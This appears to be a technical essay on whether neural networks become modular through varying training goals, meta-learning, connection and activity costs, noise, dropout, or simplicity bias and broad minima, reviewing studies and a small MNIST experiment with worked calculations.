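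### Goals that never repeat

If repeating goals is the problem, training could use a new goal each time. The team proposed switching among a large set of random goals that share the same subtasks, which they called randomly sampled modularly varying goals. For example, a network could receive pictures of two digits, d₁ and d₂, and have to output αd₁ + βd₂. The numbers α and β would change from time to time, and the network could learn about them only through the loss. The team hoped that only modular networks would be good solutions, but recognized that training might fail to keep up with the changes.

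Random goals do rule out some shortcuts. A network that stores only d₁ + d₂ can't adapt to 3d₁ + 5d₂ without learning to recognize the digits separately. But they don't rule out mixing. If one unit holds d₁ + d₂ and another holds d₁ − d₂, the network can reach any of these goals by changing two output weights. In this case,

$$3d_1+5d_2 = 4\,(d_1+d_2)-1\,(d_1-d_2)$$

So these goals force a network to keep both digits recoverable, but don't force it to represent them in separate units. Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks had the same ambiguity. Changing only α at each switch would favour separation a little, because a network with separate units would then need to change one output weight instead of two.

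A reader of the team's proposals tried a small version of this experiment with gradient training. Each training image showed two handwritten digits, d₁ and d₂, side by side, taken from the standard MNIST collection. In the fixed condition, the network learned to compute d₁ + d₂ for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. In the varying condition, it learned to compute αd₁ + βd₂, where α and β were random non-zero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed every ten epochs. Both were set to 1 for the last ten epochs, so the two conditions ended with the same task.

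To look for modules, the experimenter replaced one of the two digits and measured how much the network's activity changed:

$$\frac{\lVert v-w\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}}$$

Here v and w are the vectors of unit activities before and after the replacement, and the double bars denote a vector's length. In a modular network, the part that handles the other digit should stay the same, so the score should be lower. Over about four runs, the score averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal (spread about 0.02) and 0.55 with varying goals (spread about 0.05). Once or twice, a network with varying goals failed to learn anything.

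A drop of 19 percent is not trivial on this scale. If only one of a network's two equally active halves changes, the score is about 29 percent lower than if both changed by the same proportion. But the score can also fall for reasons unrelated to modules. Some units may be equally active for every image, which lengthens v and w without affecting their difference. Adding constant activity about 0.73 times as long as the original vector would lower the score from 0.68 to 0.55.

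The varying targets also ranged up to 144 in size, compared with 18 for the plain sum, and this difference alone could have altered the network's activity. A better comparison would have included runs with fixed α and β as large as the varying ones. The experimenter didn't disable any parts of the networks or test how fast they adapted to new goals, and wasn't satisfied with the measure. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but weak evidence that varying goals produced modules.

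### Does ordinary training contain changing goals?

Hardly anyone trains a network on deliberately alternating goals, but the loss changes even in ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each step from a small sample of the training data, called a minibatch, so each step follows a slightly different loss. The AI Safety Camp team wondered whether this could have the same kind of effect as varying goals.

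Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the average effect of minibatches. Suppose the training set consists of m minibatches with losses L̂<sub>k</sub>, and each pass uses every minibatch once. Averaged over all possible orders, training with a small learning rate η stays close to the path that infinitely small steps would follow on a modified loss:

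$$\tilde L=\hat L+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla\hat L_k\rVert^2=\hat L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla\hat L\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla\hat L_k-\nabla\hat L\rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes settings where the minibatches have different gradients. This seems to discourage interference between unrelated examples, and so perhaps to encourage modules.

However, the full penalty depends only on the lengths of the minibatch gradients. Take (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 1), the conflicting gradients from the earlier example, as the gradients of two minibatches. Their squared lengths are 1.25 and 1.64, so with η = 0.1 the penalty is (0.1/8) × 2.89, or about 0.036. If we give each minibatch its own parameters, the lengths and the penalty stay the same. They also stay the same if we change −0.8 to 0.8, so that the gradients agree. Disagreement increases the last term of the formula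 but reduces the middle term by the same amount. The preference for agreeing gradients in the section on interference came from comparing with one large joint step, which itself penalizes agreement.

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a similar preference that applies to successive steps, but either longer or better-aligned gradients can satisfy it, and neither requires modules.

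There are other reasons to doubt that minibatches have the same effect as changing goals. The penalty vanishes once a network fits every example, so it can't then favour a modular solution over an entangled one. Random minibatches also differ unsystematically, whereas modularly varying goals change one subtask or one combination and keep the rest. Finally, the derivation requires the learning rate times the number of minibatches to be small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, so other effects may matter in practice.

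Developers do change the goal more substantially when they train a language model on general text and then on particular tasks. But a single change can't have the effect that Kashtan and Alon described, which builds up over many switches.

### Training a network to adapt quickly

Programmers can also make ease of adapting part of the loss. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a program trains on many tasks in order to learn new ones faster. A method called MAML looks for starting parameters φ that give a low loss after a few steps of training on a task:

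$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L_{\tau}\big(U_{\tau}^{k}(\phi)\big)\right]$$

Here τ is a randomly chosen task, L<sub>τ</sub> is its loss, and U<sub>τ</sub><sup>k</sup>(φ) gives the parameters after k training steps on that task. If modules help a network learn these tasks faster, MAML can select directly for that benefit. The tasks still come from a chosen distribution, so the method measures adaptation to new tasks of a familiar kind.

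*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced a simpler method, Reptile. It picks a task, trains on it for k steps, moves the starting parameters a fraction ε of the way towards the result, and repeats. If ε is 1, the starting parameters move the whole way, so Reptile becomes ordinary training that switches task every k steps. The paper's analysis of Reptile therefore helps explain what switching goals can do to a single network.

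With one gradient step per task (k = 1), Reptile is the same as training on all the tasks together. With more steps, its average update has a second term, which increases the agreement between gradients from different minibatches of the same task. The second term's coefficient is (k − 1)α/2 times that of the main term, where α is the learning rate within a task. For ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, that is 4.5 percent. The second term helps the network generalize within each task, but it does nothing specific to keep different tasks in separate parts of the network.

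Nichol and colleagues also argued informally that Reptile moves towards a point close to the solutions of every task. Their argument shows how a network could become better at switching between goals without any competition. Suppose a network has three parameters. Points of the form (x, 0, 0) solve the first goal, points of the form (t, t, 1) solve the second, and training always moves the network to the nearest solution. Starting from (8, 0, 0), a switch to the second goal takes the network to (4, 4, 1), and a switch back takes it to (4, 0, 0). The next two round trips end at (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The first four switches to the second goal cover distances of 5.7, 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2, and later ones approach the minimum of 1. A network trained only on the first goal would have stayed at (8, 0, 0).

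The example shows that this kind of readiness doesn't require competition, although real networks don't always go to the nearest solution. It also shows a limitation that probably affected the retina replication. The drift leads to wherever the two sets of solutions are closest, which could just as well be the table of picture scores with a movable threshold as a modular network.

A network's outputs needn't show how ready it is to adapt. Nichol and colleagues had networks learn sine waves with random heights and phases from ten points each. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so training on all of them together would teach a network to output zero. The starting network that Reptile produced also had an output close to zero, so its loss before adaptation did not show that it could approximate a new wave after 32 steps.

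*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) uses speed of adaptation to choose between ways of dividing a problem. Suppose A causes B, and each has ten possible values. We can describe their joint distribution by the probabilities of A and of B given A, or by the probabilities of B and of A given B. Either description needs 99 numbers. If a change affects only how often each value of A occurs, a model using the first description has to relearn 9 numbers, but one using the second may have to relearn all 99. The method therefore scores each description by how quickly the model adapts after such changes, and it can adjust the choice of description by gradient descent.

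This is probably the clearest example of training that directly selects a division into parts because it makes adaptation easier. It works because the training loss, unlike an ordinary one, includes what happens after a change. It also assumes that each change affects only one or a few mechanisms. If a change affected both A and the way A causes B, the first description might require relearning all 99 numbers too.

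### Changing goals in gradient-trained networks

Few studies have yet directly tested whether changing goals makes gradient-trained networks modular. In *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals* (2020), Chen and Murata trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs, alternating between the tasks of recognizing airplanes and recognizing ships. After 600 epochs, the network could relearn the airplane task to 96.5 percent accuracy within a few epochs, while a network trained only on ships took longer.

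That comparison has several weaknesses. The network trained only on ships had to learn to recognize airplanes for the first time, while the other had already been trained to do so. Only a tenth of the photographs show airplanes, so a network that always outputs "no" would score 90 percent. The fixed-goal networks also had a learning rate ten times smaller, although Chen and Murata say that this alone could not explain the difference. They measured accuracy only on the training images. They inferred modularity from how often certain four-unit wiring patterns appeared after they removed weak connections, but such patterns need not correspond to parts with separate functions.

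More recent work has mostly started with modules or produced them without changing goals. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) alternates training between two tasks and counts how many epochs a network needs to progress after each switch. The designers build the modules in, so the experiment can measure whether modules help with switching, but not whether switching creates them. In reinforcement learning, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks that developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the researchers increased a penalty on connections. The goals did not need to change for these modules to emerge.

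*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* says that plain gradient training tends not to find modular solutions, even when the task is modular. It suggests that brains become modular early in development, through processes that evolution has shaped, and that the benefits appear later, when an already modular network learns new tasks. On this view, modules become useful when goals change, but something else produces them.

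However the modules arise, any advantage from training on changing goals depends on what the new goal shares with the earlier ones. After training on many goals of the form αd₁ + βd₂, a network should adapt easily to 7d₁ − 2d₂, because it already recognizes both digits. That training may not help if the next goal is to judge whether the same person wrote both digits, because ignoring differences in handwriting would have helped with the earlier goals.

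## Costs on connections and activity, and noise

Even when the goal stays fixed, a network can become modular if training penalizes its connections or activity, or adds noise to its units. The penalty depends only on the network and the training examples, and the random seed determines the noise, so the invariance proof still applies. Any help the resulting modules give on unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of the penalty or noise.

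### The price of a cross-connection

With a cost, training tries to lower

$$J(\theta)=\hat L(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)$$

where C is the cost and λ sets how much it counts relative to the loss. A connection between two modules is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ times its cost. The two cancelling cross-connections added to the eight-node network earlier don't lower the loss at all, so even a tiny cost favours the network without them. The loss alone gives no reason to prefer either network, though gradient training may have preferences of its own without any penalty.

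Three common penalties are the number of connections, the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2). In plain gradient training, an L2 penalty is the same as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step.

These costs differ in how they treat mixing. Suppose two hidden units have to carry two numbers, u and v. One unit can hold u and the other v, or they can hold (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The next layer can recover both numbers either way, but the cost of the incoming connections may differ:

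| Cost | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 2 | 4 |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 2.83 |
| L2 penalty | 2 | 2 |

The L2 penalty is the same for mixed and separate units because the mixed units are a rotation of the separate ones, and a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squares.

The L1 penalty is also better at removing connections that are only slightly useful. Suppose the loss depends on the weight w of a cross-connection as (w − 0.05)², and λ is 0.2. Near w = 0, increasing the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1 but raises the L1 penalty at a rate of 0.2, so the best weight is exactly zero. An L2 penalty with the same λ is nearly flat near zero, so it only shrinks the weight from 0.05 to about 0.042.

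### Connection costs in simulated evolution

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested a connection cost in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). They evolved networks for the eight-pixel retina task with a fixed goal, "L and R", for 25,000 generations. Selection depended only on performance in one condition, and in the other it also favoured a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The algorithm took this cost into account only a quarter of the time, to make performance matter more.

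Over 50 runs of each kind, the median Q was 0.18 for performance alone and 0.42 with the cost. The modules often matched the task. The division with the highest Q put the left and right pixels in different groups in 56 percent of runs with the cost and in none without it. The networks also performed better with the cost, perhaps because smaller networks have fewer parameters to get right. The median network gave the right answer for every picture with the cost and for 98 percent of pictures without it.

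The researchers also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone didn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were highly modular.

To test adaptation, Clune and colleagues took networks evolved with and without the cost that were perfect at "L and R" and changed the goal to "L or R". The networks evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect at the new goal, while the others needed 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

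This is probably the clearest example of a benefit on an unfamiliar task that is a by-product of selection for something else. The original networks evolved without the new goal, so selection can't have favoured modules for their usefulness on it. The connection cost favoured sparse connections, which tended to form modules, and the modules were useful because the new goal needed the same judgments about left and right.

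However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the speedup came from modularity, because the cost also made the networks smaller and still applied after the goal changed. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost also produced hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Hierarchy improved adaptability even after they controlled for modularity, so it may explain part of the speedup.

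A high Q is also weaker evidence of useful modules when connections are penalized. The penalty raised Q even on a task with no separate parts (deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on), though Q was lower there than on the modular task. Among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection penalties also tended to be more modular, whatever their performance. Sparse wiring accounts for some of the rise in Q, so the match between the groups and the two sides of the retina is better evidence of useful modules.

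These networks evolved by mutation, so gradient training may not respond the same way. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan in which a preference for short connections made a network more modular under one learning algorithm. A later researcher failed to reproduce this with other algorithms. But a connection penalty did produce modules in the reinforcement learning networks mentioned earlier.

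### How a cost can prevent memorization

A connection cost can also help a network produce combinations it has never met. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, treated the cost as a form of regularization, the general name in machine learning for methods that stop a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another and together determine an organism's form. Its fitness in a given environment was

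$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{P\cdot S}{N}\right)-\lambda\,C(B)$$

Here P lists the organism's N traits, S lists the traits that suit the environment, and B contains the strengths of the connections between genes. The first term is 1 when every trait in P matches S.

The target organisms had four parts, such as wings and antennae, and each part had two useful forms. This gives 16 combinations, or eight if we count a pattern and its exact opposite as one. During evolution, the target alternated among only three of these eight. The researchers then started the evolved network from random gene activity to see which patterns it produced.

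Without a cost, the network mostly produced the three familiar patterns. An L2 cost or random noise in the targets made new patterns more common, but one of the eight never appeared. An L1 cost produced all eight in the right proportions.

Three targets encourage memorization because any two parts are correlated in the training targets, even though they are independent in the full set. If each target scores +1 when the two parts have matching forms and −1 when they don't, the three scores can't add up to zero. The weakest possible correlation between parts is one third, while traits within the same part are perfectly correlated. A suitable cost can therefore remove the connections that represent accidental links between parts and keep the stronger ones within each part.

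The L1 cost worked over a range of strengths that included λ = 0.22, but at λ = 0.4 it prevented the network from learning even the familiar patterns. A cost could also remove a useful connection between two parts that depend on each other weakly.

This mechanism doesn't require competition between lineages. Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a single genotype and kept a mutation only if it improved fitness in the current environment. The goals changed, but alternating between them without a cost never produced the full set of patterns, no matter how quickly or slowly they changed.

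### Which training data make separate units cheaper

A cost on activity can favour either separate or mixed units, depending on which combinations of values occur in training. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out the exact condition for a simple network that has to reproduce its inputs. The inputs are a list of factors s, such as the position and colour of an object, and the hidden units have activities z:

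$$z=W_{\text{in}}s+b_{\text{in}},\qquad s=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z\ge 0$$

Among all networks that do this perfectly, the theory looks for the one with the least energy:

$$\left\langle \lVert z\rVert^2\right\rangle+\lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the training examples, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. Like the firing rates of neurons, activities can't be negative, so each unit needs a bias large enough to keep its activity at or above zero on every training example, and that bias uses energy.

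Dorrell and colleagues call the network modular if each hidden unit responds to at most one factor. For two factors, measured from their averages, the cheapest network is modular exactly when this inequality holds for all nonzero w₁ and w₂:

$$\left(\min_i\left[w_1s_1^{(i)}+w_2s_2^{(i)}\right]\right)^2+2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle\;>\;\left(w_1\min_i s_1^{(i)}\right)^2+\left(w_2\min_i s_2^{(i)}\right)^2$$

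Here i runs over the training examples, and we choose the sign of each factor so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. The first term on the left is the squared bias of a unit that mixes the factors, and the second corrects for their correlation. The right side is the sum of the squared biases of two separate units. The value of λ doesn't matter, because for a given strength of encoding, separate units already have the lowest weight cost.

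Suppose the training examples are the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally common. Two separate units can hold s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. Each has an average squared activity of 2, for a total of 4. Two mixed units can hold (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + √2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + √2. They need the larger bias because both factors can lower a unit's activity at once, and this raises the total to 6. The weight penalty is the same in both cases, so separate units are better. This agrees with the inequality, whose left side is (|w₁| + |w₂|)² and whose right side is only w₁² + w₂².

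If the examples are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), only one factor at a time differs from zero. The separate units still need a bias of 1, and their total is 3. The mixed units now need a bias of only 1/√2, because the two factors never lower a unit's activity at the same time. Their total is 2, so mixing gives the lower total. In the inequality, the left side is the larger of w₁² and w₂², which is less than their sum.

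In the second case, the energy cost favours the mixed network, which does worse on unfamiliar inputs. The corner (−1, −1) never occurs in training. If the units cut off negative values at zero, the separate units still reproduce this corner correctly, but the first mixed unit would need a negative activity, so the mixed network outputs (−0.5, −0.5) instead. It also gets (−1, 1) wrong. Neither error shows up in the training examples.

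The condition depends much more on which extreme combinations occur than on how many combinations are missing. Suppose a network of this kind has to reproduce the values of the two digits a and b. The 80 training pairs used earlier include the corners (0, 0), (0, 9), (9, 0) and (9, 9). Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimum is modular when all such corners are present, so leaving out the other 20 pairs doesn't cause mixing. But if we leave out only the ten pairs whose digits add up to 3 or less, the inequality fails and the optimal network mixes the digits.

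Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They trained one network to output which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. With penalties on weights and activity, and units whose activity couldn't be negative, the hidden units specialized in either region or position when the two were independent. Removing corner combinations from training made the units increasingly mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that kept all the corners also caused less mixing than equally strong ones that removed corners. Without the penalties and the ban on negative activity, the hidden layer didn't separate region from position even when they were independent.

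The exact theorem requires perfect reproduction of every training example, so a single very rare corner can determine whether the optimum is modular. When the researchers allowed some error, very rare examples did not affect the best network. The rare modules and tests in earlier sections likewise had little effect on what a network learned.

### Why only some kinds of noise work

Noise inside a network can act like a cost on activity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* tested this on a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers of 32 units. During training, the researchers added noise to each unit's activity h, with variance proportional to |h|<sup>α</sup>.

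With α = 0, the noise was the same size for every unit, and the networks did not become modular. With α = 1, the variance of the noise grew in proportion to activity, as it roughly does in real neurons (Poisson-like noise). With α = 2, the standard deviation grew in proportion to activity (multiplicative noise). With either α = 1 or α = 2, the connections formed four separate blocks, one for each input.

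For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds on average

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{j}\left(\sum_k W_{kj}^2\right)|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

to the squared error, where σ sets the strength of the noise and W<sub>kj</sub> is the weight from hidden unit j to output k. Noise in a unit reaches each output multiplied by the corresponding weight, so its variance is multiplied by the weight squared.

When α = 0, the activity drops out and only an L2 penalty remains. As with u and v, this penalty is indifferent between separate and mixed units. When α is above zero, noise costs more in units that are more active, so the bias matters. We can apply the formula to the separate and mixed units from the two examples above, with σ = 1:

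| Training examples | Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of the square | Constant | 2 | 2 |
| Corners of the square | Poisson-like | 2 | 2.83 |
| Corners of the square | Multiplicative | 4 | 6 |
| One factor at a time | Constant | 2 | 2 |
| One factor at a time | Poisson-like | 2 | 1.41 |
| One factor at a time | Multiplicative | 3 | 2 |

So activity-dependent noise also favours mixing when the extreme combinations are missing. The experiment drew its four inputs independently from a fixed range, which favoured modules. The formula also explains why multiplicative noise didn't produce modules in a linear network without biases. The network's units could go negative, so mixing didn't require a larger bias.

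The researchers turned the formula into a penalty that can be used without noise. For multiplicative noise, the penalty is each unit's squared activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, added up over all layers. This "weighted-activity" penalty produced the same four blocks. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some units permanently inactive. The weighted penalty mostly avoids this because it is small for units with small outgoing weights, so they can become active again. An L2 penalty on the weights produced no modules. The weighted penalty had less effect with tanh or sigmoid units, whose activity levels off.

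The modules also matched the computation in a harder task that required mixing two of the inputs. When the mixing had to happen before the nonlinear functions, the trained network mixed those inputs in its first layer and kept four separate blocks afterwards. When it had to happen after, the network mixed the signals only in its last layer.

Modules of this kind were more robust to noise. With enough training data, networks trained with the weighted penalty made smaller errors than those trained with an L2 penalty when the researchers added noise at test time. The penalty measures something close to this robustness, so the result is weak evidence of how the networks would handle unfamiliar inputs.

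The evidence on compositional generalization comes from the networks described earlier, whose designers separated the blocks in advance. These networks were trained with ordinary weight decay and no noise. In one test, the two inputs had the same sign in the training points and different signs in the test points. Fully connected networks usually did much worse on the test points than separated ones. In some settings, though, about two or three of twenty separated networks learned a function that fit the training points but not the test points.

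The experiments therefore don't show that modules produced by noise or the weighted penalty generalize in this way. The benefit may also be limited. The number of examples needed for the penalty to produce modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the network first has to learn from nearby examples which inputs each output ignores. If modules appear only once training has densely covered the possible inputs, few new combinations remain for them to help with.

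### Dropout and copies of units

Dropout is also activity-dependent noise. If training sets a unit's activity h to zero with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph², which grows with activity in the same way as multiplicative noise. In the task with four separate functions, dropout with p = 0.05 produced modular connections.

But dropout can also raise a modularity score without dividing a task into parts. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying the strength of dropout and of L1 and L2 penalties. They scored how similarly each pair of hidden units behaved, then used the modularity score Q to look for groups of similar units, so Q here measures shared behaviour instead of wiring.

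The researchers had expected L1 penalties to increase Q and L2 penalties to have little effect, but both increased it modestly. Dropout increased Q far more than either penalty, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units.

Lange and colleagues attribute the effect of dropout to redundancy, which they say has little to do with what people usually mean by a module. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became nearly identical.

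Dropout favours copies of a unit. Suppose one unit contributes h to an output through a weight of 1. If two copies replace it, each with a weight of ½, and training drops them independently, the variance of the resulting error is half as large. This reduction occurs whether or not the task has separate parts.

The groups also depended on how the researchers defined similarity. Units that responded similarly to inputs often did not affect the output similarly. We would expect the two definitions to agree in a modular network for the two-digit task, because the units that respond to a also determine f(a). Recognizing a single handwritten digit may not divide into parts, so the networks trained to do it may have had no useful modules to find.

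### When a cost favours sharing or is too weak

A connection cost can discourage separate modules when two tasks need the same intermediate result. Suppose a hidden unit with ten incoming connections computes that result. Sharing the unit takes 12 connections, ten in and two out, while giving each task its own copy takes 22. The cost therefore favours sharing, even though removing the shared unit would impair performance on both tasks. The result is a module for the common subtask, like the shared motifs described earlier.

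It is uncertain whether the weight decay that developers use in large models has much effect on modularity. The L2 penalty is the same for rotated versions of the same code, and it had modest or no effects in the small networks described here. It can still remove connections that do nothing, but this may take a long time. In plain gradient training with a step size of 0.01, an unused weight shrinks to about 37 percent of its size in 500 steps at the largest L2 penalty that Lange and colleagues tried (λ = 0.1), but takes five million steps at the smallest (λ = 0.00001). If a connection lowers the loss even slightly, the penalty can shrink its weight without removing it.

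## Simplicity bias and broad minima

Training can also favor some solutions over others without an added penalty or noise. Many parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more of these settings than others. If training tends to find the functions with the most settings, and modular networks are common among those settings, modules could appear without a penalty on connections. The number of settings that fit the training data depends only on the network and the training examples, so any benefit on unfamiliar inputs would again be a by-product.

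### Why simple functions take up more parameter space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. If we choose the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of parameter space that f takes up. They argue that simple functions take up most of the space.

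*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives some intuition for this with the example of monkeys typing at random on keyboards with M keys. The chance of typing a particular text of 1,000 digits directly is 1/M<sup>1000</sup>. But if a computer runs whatever the monkeys type as a program, they can produce the text 010101… by typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times, which has a chance of 1/M<sup>21</sup>. An irregular text has no such short program, so it remains extremely unlikely.

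For a network, the corresponding bound is

$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here K̃(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f. No program can calculate the exact length for every function, so researchers use substitutes, such as the compressed size of the function's list of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit.

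The bound means that a complex function can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare. It shows that any functions a network favours must be simple, but it doesn't prove that the network favours some functions over others.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a small network with seven on/off inputs and one on/off output, which has 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. When the network's parameters were set at random, some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), or about 1 percent for the most common one. All the common functions had short descriptions. In a larger image network, the most common labellings of 1,000 photographs were also the simpler ones.

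### Counting the two-digit task

For example, in the two-digit task with 80 training pairs and single-digit answers, a program could have a switch and 100 slots, each holding one digit. When the switch is set to "table", each slot holds the answer to one pair. When it is set to "factored", the program reads f and g from the first 20 slots, adds the two values it needs and keeps the last digit, so the other 80 slots don't affect the output.

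Suppose we set the switch and the slots at random. In the table position, 80 slots have to hold the right answers, and the probability of that is 10<sup>−80</sup>. In the factored position, only one function fits the training data. Ten settings of the first 20 slots produce it, because we can add a constant to f and subtract it from g, so the probability is 10/10<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−19</sup>. Among settings that fit the training data, the factored ones therefore outnumber the tables by 10<sup>61</sup> to one, even though only one of the 10<sup>20</sup> functions that fit is factored.

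The factored function's advantage comes from the 80 unused slots, which can hold anything. The advantage would remain even if only one setting in a billion used the factored position, but it would disappear if the program had no factored position. Which functions are simple depends on the network, and we can't assume that f(a) + g(b) is simple for a real one. The network in *Complexity Induction* that got every unseen combination of colour and shape wrong evidently wasn't biased towards a solution of this kind.

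### From random parameters to trained ones

Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training, though not random, reaches the parameter settings with zero training error in roughly the proportions that random sampling would. To test this, they trained the small network many times and compared how often training found each function with its estimated probability under random sampling. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. But they had to use variants of stochastic gradient descent, because the plain version didn't reach zero error on this task, and they say that the question needs much more work.

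If the assumption holds, a known theorem limits the error on fresh examples. Let P(U) be the probability that a random parameter setting fits all m training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the average error ε of the trained networks satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

The limit on error is low when random parameters are relatively likely to fit the data, which is the case when a simple function fits. On a two-class version of the handwritten digits, the limit for one network was 13.4 percent and its actual error was 2.3 percent. On small colour photographs, the limit was 48.5 percent, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0 percent. The theorem covers only test examples from the training distribution, so a function can be simple, do well on those examples and still be wrong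 on all the missing digit pairs.

### Simple shapes in evolution

Johnston and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulated evolution. Their genomes describe square tiles whose edges stick to certain other edges, and the tiles assemble themselves into a shape. Selection favoured all 16-tile shapes equally. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, 17 have the highest degrees of symmetry. These 17 made up about 30 percent of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

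Symmetric shapes are common because they need fewer kinds of edge, so more of the genome can vary without changing the shape. Random mutations therefore produce them much more often, and selection can act only on what mutations produce. How often a shape evolved closely matched how often it appeared among randomly chosen genomes.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that simplicity may also help modules emerge. Simple structures tolerate more mutations, so a simple protein might gain a patch that binds to another protein without losing its original function. This is speculation, and in their own model simplicity can also make parts harder to change separately. A symmetric shape has a short description because it uses the same kind of tile in several places, but a mutation to that tile then changes every copy at once.

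In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018), simulated evolution produced modularity when mutations favoured simplicity. The researchers built in that preference, so the result doesn't show where such a bias would come from.

### Free parameters inside a module

A minimum of the loss is broad if we can change the parameters a lot, in many directions, without raising the loss much. Broad minima take up more parameter space, so gradient descent is probably more likely to reach them.

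John Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, argued that broad minima should tend to be modular. Suppose the part of a network that computes a function f has 100 parameters, and the rest of the network uses only the ten values f(0) to f(9). Keeping these values fixed puts ten conditions on the 100 parameters, so we can still vary the parameters in about 90 independent directions.

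Wentworth also gave an argument from curvature. For two parameters, let h₁₁ and h₂₂ be the loss's curvature along each one, and h₁₂ the interaction between them. Researchers often measure breadth by the determinant h₁₁h₂₂ − h₁₂². Wentworth concluded that a minimum is broadest when the interaction is small, as it is between modules. But the calculation points the other way. Near the minimum, the area in which the loss rises by less than ε is

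$$\frac{2\pi\varepsilon}{\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}-h_{12}^2}}$$

If both curvatures are 1, the area is 6.3ε without interaction and 10.5ε with h₁₂ = 0.8. With the separate curvatures fixed, interaction makes the minimum broader because a change in one parameter can offset a change in the other, which produces a long valley.

### The whole network is also one module

In the discussion of *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, where Wentworth repeated his argument about free parameters, a reader raised a different objection. We can treat any network as one big module whose insides can also change in many ways without affecting its output, so the argument applies equally to a network with no internal divisions. Another participant added that the argument needs to show that two modules with n/2 parameters each have more freedom than one with n. At first sight they have less, because the network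 has to produce particular values in two places instead of one.

The AI Safety Camp team reported in one of its *Selection Theorems* posts that modular solutions did seem to be broader in its experiments with simple networks on the retina task. It gave no figures and asked others to replicate the result. A later post by the team derived what determines breadth. For a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared-error loss, a small change δ in the parameters raises the loss to about

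$$\hat L(\theta+\delta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_j \delta_j\,\frac{\partial y_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^{2}$$

where y<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the output on training example i. The inner sum is the change in that output. A direction is flat if this change is zero on every training example, and stiff otherwise. The number of independent stiff directions is the number of independent ways in which the parameters can alter the outputs on the training examples.

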